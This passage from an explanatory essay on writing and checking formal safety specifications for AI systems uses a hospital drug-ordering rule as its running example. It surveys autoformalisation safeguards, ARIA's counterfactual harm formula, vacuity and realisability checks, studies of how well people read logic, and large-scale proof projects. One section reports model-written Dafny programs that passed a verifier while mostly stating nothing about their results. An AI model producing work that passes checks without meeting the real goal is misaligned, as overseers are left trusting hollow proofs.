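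Every stage started from a correct, hand-written input, so 78% is not the success rate of the whole pipeline. If the stages fail independently, only about 44% of requirements would pass all three. The sorting stage also depends on the world model's simplifications. In this model, stationary machines had infinite resources, so it could not be used to study a machine running out of supplies.

Another safeguard is to have several models translate the same text independently. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon system that does this to check chatbots' answers against company policies. The system first turns the policy into logical rules. Three models then translate the answer, and a solver (a program that decides questions of logic) compares their translations. The system approves the answer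 only if the translations agree and the answer follows from the rules.

In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues report that this raised "soundness" from 98.4% to 99.4%. Soundness here is the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. Among the answers the system approved, the share of mistakes fell from 7.8% to 5.6%. But it also approved only 15% of valid answers, down from 28%. After several hours of human review of the rules for an airline's refund policy, the system made no wrongful approvals in 62 test cases and recognised 45% of valid answers, up from 25%.

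Agreement between translations can also come from a shared misreading. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) studied 20 security requirements from Amazon's cloud business, and choosing the most common translation gave an unsafe formula for five of them. The paper's method ranks the candidate translations from strictest to loosest. For the hospital, these might be "order within 12 hours", "order within 24 hours" and "order eventually". The search starts from a candidate that is strict enough, and at each step a language model judges only the cases that the next candidate would newly allow. An order after 18 hours still counts as "within a day", so the search moves from 12 hours to 24. It stops at 24 hours because an order after three days, which "order eventually" would allow, does not count.

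If the model wrongly rejects a step, the hospital gets a rule that is stricter than necessary but safe. Only a wrong acceptance is dangerous. The safe direction is reversed for an assumption, such as the supplier's delivery time, because the formula must not assume more than the supplier promises. The method chose a safe formula in all 20 cases. In a larger set of 152 statements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices, but they inspected only suspicious cases, so there may have been more.

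A translation can also be tested by a round trip. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a model formalise a rule, translate the formula back into English and formalise that English version, then check whether the two formulas are equivalent. A mismatch reveals an error, but a match is weaker evidence that the translation is correct, because if the model leaves a 24-hour limit out of the first formula, the limit will be missing from the second too.

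### What carries over from mathematics

Much of the research on autoformalisation concerns mathematics, where the source text is largely complete and precise. Unlike a pharmacist's request, a textbook theorem usually states its assumptions and uses terms with agreed definitions. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, therefore reserves "autoformalisation" for translating complete texts and treats the formalisation of incomplete requests as a separate problem. One of Lahiri's examples is an instruction to remove duplicates from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one 2 or deleting both, and only the person who gave the instruction knows which they meant.

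Researchers have used language models to formalise mathematics since at least 2022, often in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. Studies cited in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) use automatic checks to improve the form of the translations and to evaluate whether they match the source. Others apply similar methods to planning, games and legal reasoning. An and colleagues point out that work on mathematics typically assumes that somebody has already formalised the background theory, so the model only has to translate the new problem.

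The methods for checking translated theorems can also be used for safety requirements, because software can compare alternative translations of both. But a hospital has no ready-made library that defines "usable vial". Mistakes are also harder to notice. A mistranslated theorem often turns out to be false or trivial, which alerts the mathematician. But if a translator drops the time limit from the ordering rule, the result is still a sensible requirement that a good system can meet.

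### Whether anyone can formalise "harm"

A hospital can define a stock-out, but a general definition of safety depends on words such as "harm", which have no agreed formal meaning. Some critics conclude that no formal specification can capture real-world safety. Dalrymple made answering this objection the purpose of TA1, the part of ARIA's programme that builds the modelling tools.

ARIA's reply is to define harm within a world model and apply the limit described earlier, which compares the AI with doing nothing. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) gives the formula:

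E<sub>ω∼Ω</sub>( ∃v:V Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

Here ω is one way everything outside the AI's control could turn out, such as which patients arrive and which lorries are late. Ω describes how likely each possibility is. The two WorldModel terms are the histories that follow from the same ω, one with the AI in control and one with the AI doing nothing. The expression ∃v:V means "there is someone, v, in the group V", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". E averages over all possibilities, counting 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, which gives the probability that the statement is true. The formula therefore means that the chance of anyone suffering harm under the AI that they would otherwise have escaped must be below 1 in 10,000.

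There are good reasons to define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue that any definition of harm based only on what actually happened will conflict with basic intuitions in some situations. Ammann kept this kind of comparison in ARIA's 2026 thesis.

The formula counts only harm that would not have happened anyway. Suppose engineers simulate 100,000 years at the hospital, and patients come to harm under the AI in 80 of them. In 72 of those years, the same patients would have come to harm anyway. Only the other eight years count against the AI, which gives a probability of 0.8 in 10,000, so it passes. The formula gives no credit for preventing harm. An AI that prevented harm in 400 of the simulated years but caused new harm in 12 would fail.

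The modeller still has to decide what counts as harm. A dose that arrives two hours late may or may not count. Dalrymple's revised thesis uses "Injured" as its example of a condition to define, which is narrower than harm and easier to define. The modeller must also choose whom to include in V. If the AI buys up scarce vials and another hospital runs out, the harm counts only if V includes that hospital's patients and the world model covers its supply.

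"Do nothing" also needs a definition. If it means that nobody orders the drug, the shelves soon empty in every simulated year. Almost any patient harmed by a later shortage under the AI would have been harmed anyway, so even a very bad ordering system could pass. It is more useful to compare the AI with the pharmacist's current way of ordering.

ARIA's reply therefore shows that harm can be defined formally, but it does not produce agreement on which definition to use. It also makes the specification harder to test against experience. The hospital can count its stock-outs, but it can never observe the same year without the AI, so the half of the formula that describes that year depends entirely on the world model.

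## Checking that a formal specification says what people meant

Once the hospital has a formula for its ordering rule, somebody has to confirm that it matches what the staff and patients wanted. Software cannot do this alone, because there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", as Lahiri points out. An oracle, in software testing, is a source of right answers. But the formula is in temporal logic, which most of the hospital's stakeholders cannot read, and most people who can read it have never worked in a pharmacy.

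### Two ways for the ordering rule to fail

The rule G(low → F≤24h order) requires an order within 24 hours of *low*, which now means the moment stock drops to 60 usable vials.

If the translator drops the time limit and writes G(low → F order), an order sent a year late would satisfy the formula. To a pharmacist, this formula looks almost the same as the one with the time limit.

The other failure, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction, can occur with the formula intact. If the stock sensor breaks and keeps reporting 200 vials, the system never records *low*. The rule then never requires an order, so it holds at every moment while the refrigerator empties.

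### What software can check

Some faults in a specification don't depend on what the stakeholders meant, so software can look for them without asking anyone. A consistency check determines whether any trace satisfies every rule. In *Little Tricky Logic*, a study of people's mistakes with linear temporal logic (LTL), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) often saw the formula G(red) U (not red), which requires a light to be red forever until it stops being red. No trace can satisfy this formula if the light starts out red.

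Contradictions do the most damage when they are between assumptions. Suppose one engineer assumes that the supplier always delivers within five days, and another adds an assumption that Christmas deliveries take at least seven. No possible year fits both assumptions, so an engineer can prove anything about "every possible year", including that the hospital never runs out of supplies.

Rules can also be consistent but impossible to implement. Suppose the finance director adds that the system must not place orders at weekends. A year in which stock runs low only on weekdays satisfies both rules, so they pass the consistency check. But a rush of patients could push stock down to 60 early on a Saturday, and the system would have to break one rule or the other. A realisability check tests whether any system could keep all the rules, whatever happens around it. Newcomb and Ochoa note that NASA's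 FRET can convert requirements into models that other programs analyse for realisability. The result depends on the assumptions. If the hospital can rule out a sudden rush, the system can order early enough never to run low at a weekend. Neither check would catch the missing time limit, because leaving it out only makes the rule easier to keep.

A vacuity check looks for rules that a system satisfies for trivial reasons. One method is to replace part of the rule with something impossible and run the verification again. Suppose the rule is "whenever stock runs low, an order is placed". If the system also satisfies "whenever stock runs low, 1 = 2", then stock never runs low in the model and the original rule never required an order. Somebody still has to interpret the warning, because a good system might never let stock run low, in which case nothing is wrong.

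The vacuity check would reveal the broken sensor only if the world model includes sensors that break. The hospital's proof assumed that recorded stock matches what is in the refrigerator. Under that assumption, stock runs low in the model, so the check passes and the failure appears only in the real hospital. As an extra safeguard, Ammann wants tools that check, while a system is running, whether new observations fit the world model. A weekly hand count of the vials would be enough to check the sensor.

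Other tests compare the specification with examples of right and wrong behaviour. In Lahiri's terms, a specification is sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. (Amazon's researchers used "soundness" for something else.) A tester starts with examples known to be correct, all of which the specification should accept. The tester then alters them so that they become wrong, and measures completeness as the share of altered examples that the specification rejects. For the hospital, the test might look like this:

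| What happens after stock drops to 60 | Pharmacist's verdict | Rule without a time limit | Rule with the 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system orders 200 vials six hours later | Right | Accepts | Accepts |
| The system orders 200 vials a year later | Wrong | Accepts | Rejects |
| The system never orders | Wrong | Rejects | Rejects |
| The system orders one vial six hours later | Wrong | Accepts | Accepts |

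Both rules are sound on this small test. The first rejects one of the three wrong behaviours and the second rejects two. The time limit does not rule out the behaviour in the last row, because nobody specified how much the system should order. The earlier definition of *low*, which required a new order every day until the delivery arrived, would have failed the soundness test by rejecting the first row.

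Such tests can find gaps that experts overlook. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, without duplicates. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", yet a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Automated testing found the problem, and the corrected version requires an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. Across the whole evaluation, the tests found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that the human reviewers had missed. A hospital could make the same mistake by specifying only that every order goes to an approved supplier, because a system that never orders anything would satisfy that rule.

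The results are only as good as the examples. Lahiri notes that the altered examples need to resemble mistakes that people and AI make. Somebody also has to think of the one-vial order before the test can include it.

These gaps can remain even when a high proportion of proofs succeed. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used a method from an earlier study to have Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language with its own verifier. On one benchmark, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% included no statement of what the result should be, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a condition defined in the specification. For the others, the verifier had proved properties such as that the programs finish running, but not that they give the right answer.

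These figures are partly due to the method, whose worked example did not include a statement about the result. A programmer can also write a meaningful condition without referring to the result, so a missing reference does not prove that the condition is vacuous. Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires the reference, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on two other benchmarks.

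### Whether people can read the formulas

Researchers often claim that people can readily interpret formal specifications. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic. None had tested the claim on anyone but the papers' own authors.

Siu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods. After some practice, each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed the starting positions and a specification, written in signal temporal logic, of what the blue team could do. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. They earned money for each correct answer.

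Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have an expected score of 50%. Participants usually approved both the valid specifications and those that allowed the blue team to lose. A hospital reviewer with the same habit would approve the rule with no time limit.

People who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. All the participants were new to the task, so a pharmacist checking rules about a familiar pharmacy may do better. The researchers warn against using the scores to predict real-world performance.

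Greenman and colleagues compared how well people read and write LTL formulas. Two of them had attended a talk that introduced LTL with a mistake, which neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of the logic noticed. After a first round to develop the questions, the team tested 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who had used or at least encountered LTL, and 11 students from a later year. When translating formulas into English, the two student groups got 23% and 24% wrong and the researchers 15%. When translating English into formulas, both student groups got 47% wrong and the researchers 28%.

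The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out the "always" operator, G. Without it, the hospital's ordering rule would apply only at the first moment of the year.

Participants also judged whether single traces satisfied a given formula. The researchers found misconceptions behind 82 of these 728 answers, or about 11%, though a confusing notation caused some further errors. Judging a single trace seems easier than working out everything a formula allows.

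### Translating the formula back into English

A hospital could translate the formula back into plain language so that its pharmacist doesn't have to read symbols. Siu and colleagues tested a simple version of this, using the raw formula in some cases, the same content as indented English text in others, and a decision tree in the rest. Participants preferred the text, but the researchers detected no difference in accuracy.

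Unfamiliar symbols are therefore only part of the difficulty. A pharmacist may read "whenever stock drops to 60, the system later places an order" and agree with it without realising that "later" would allow the system to wait until next year.

Language models can write more natural explanations than a fixed set of rules. Newcomb and Ochoa asked each model for a short explanation along with its formula, and found the explanations helpful for difficult translations. But a model that misinterprets the requirement or its own formula may repeat the error in its explanation. In the manual-override example, the explanation might describe the override as forbidden in the two exceptional conditions. The reader would then see an accurate paraphrase of the requirement next to a formula that does not enforce it.

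The hospital can reduce this risk by giving a second model only the formula and the definitions of its terms, so that it cannot just reword the original sentence. The second model may still make the same logical mistake as the first, or produce a fluent summary such as "the system reorders when stock is low", which fits the rule with or without its time limit.

Newcomb and Ochoa also recommend ltl2timeline, which draws an LTL formula as a timeline. The tool works from the formula, so a mistaken explanation cannot affect the timeline. They measured how accurately models translated requirements, but did not test whether explanations or timelines helped non-experts spot errors.

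### Asking about concrete cases

Siu and colleagues suggested two other remedies: having people choose between several specifications, and showing them examples of the behaviour each one allows. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool for programmers that combines similar ideas. The programmer asks for a function in plain English, and a language model writes several candidate programs and a set of tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate, then shows the programmer a test that some candidates pass and others fail.

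One request was for a function that recognises lowercase letters joined by an underscore. Some candidates accepted "aa_bb_cc" and others did not, so TiCoder would ask whether the function should accept it. If the programmer says no, TiCoder discards the candidates that accept it.

To choose the next question, TiCoder scores how evenly each option would split the candidates, dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger. A five–five split scores 1 and a nine–one split scores 0.11. High scores are better because an even split eliminates half of the candidates whichever way the programmer answers.

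The hospital could use the same approach to settle what "within a day" means without the pharmacist having to read a formula. Suppose the candidates are "within 24 hours", "by midnight the same day" and "by the end of the next working day". The tool describes a case in which stock drops to 60 at 9 a.m. on Friday and the order goes out at 8 a.m. on Saturday. If the pharmacist accepts this, the tool rules out "by midnight the same day". It then describes the same case with the order going out at 4 p.m. on Monday. If the pharmacist rejects that, only "within 24 hours" remains.

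Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 professional programmers. According to Lahiri, the share of AI-written code that the programmers judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%, and they reported less mental effort. In a separate simulation, a reference program replaced the user and always answered correctly. Within five questions, the rate of correct code rose by an average of about 46 percentage points across four models and two sets of Python problems. Real users make mistakes, so the simulation is closer to a best case.

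The method can reveal a misunderstanding only if the candidates differ on it. If every candidate counts expired vials as usable, comparing them won't produce a question about expiry dates. The interviewer has to bring up expiry dates earlier, or somebody has to add a candidate that excludes expired vials.

### From small programs to a hospital

TiCoder's users judged tests of short functions, where a person can usually work out the right output in a few seconds. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that the approach may not work when users cannot tell whether a test is right. The pharmacist would find a year of deliveries, admissions and expiry dates much harder to judge. The tool could instead show a few days at a time, but a shortage that builds up over months might not be visible in any of them.

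The risk limit is harder to check, because no single trace can violate it. The pharmacist can say whether a trace contains a stock-out, which tests the definition of a stock-out. Testing the threshold means comparing frequencies, for example by showing people 10,000 simulated years with ten stock-outs and another 10,000 with a hundred. Those frequencies come from the world model, so a mistake in that model would mislead everyone who looked at them.

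Specifications are harder to check with a group than with one person. When one programmer rejects a test, TiCoder can treat the answer as a fact about what that programmer wants. But suppose three stakeholders are deciding what counts as a stock-out. The pharmacist would tolerate borrowing from a ward or using a substitute drug, but not delaying a dose. The finance director would tolerate substitutes and delays but not borrowing, and the patient representative would tolerate borrowing and delays but not substitutes. If they vote on each practice separately, all three pass by two votes to one, and the resulting definition is looser than any of them wanted.

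A tool that shows people concrete cases can reveal such differences, which is useful even if it cannot resolve them. Ammann's plan for TA1.3 includes tools that would help people audit a specification by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

### Who specified the 123 libraries

In October 2026, proof became practical enough for researchers to apply it to ordinary software in bulk. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs ran to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. A proof checker can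 check all of those lines, but people still need to examine the specifications and the model of the computer.

Most of the project's specifications came from fuzz tests the libraries already had, so they did not have to be elicited. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library many generated inputs to try to make it fail. OpenNET reports that software converted these tests into formal specifications automatically, and Claude then proved that no input up to a set size would cause a failure. The people who wrote the tests had therefore already chosen which parts of each library to examine, and the conversion extended their checks from a sample of inputs to every input within the size limit.

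The property was also unusually easy to agree on. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes it as a guarantee that the compiled programs exit normally, without a crash or a memory error. The guarantee covers 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a modelled environment of RISC-V processors and Linux. Almost nobody wants a library to crash, so the researchers did not have to ask each library's users what they meant by safe.

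Such a specification is sound for nearly everyone but far from complete. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black rectangle could pass unless a test also checked the output. OpenNET mentions a more demanding case, where Claude helped to prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to a published standard. The standard is written in English, so someone must check that its formal version matches the text. They can at least work from an existing text whose details engineers have debated for decades.

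A hospital has no published standard for its own ordering rules and no existing tests to convert. Its incident reports are the closest thing it has to a set of tests. They describe real shortages and near misses, which an engineer could turn into traces that the specification should reject. The pharmacist would still have to review the reports and decide which ones to include as tests.
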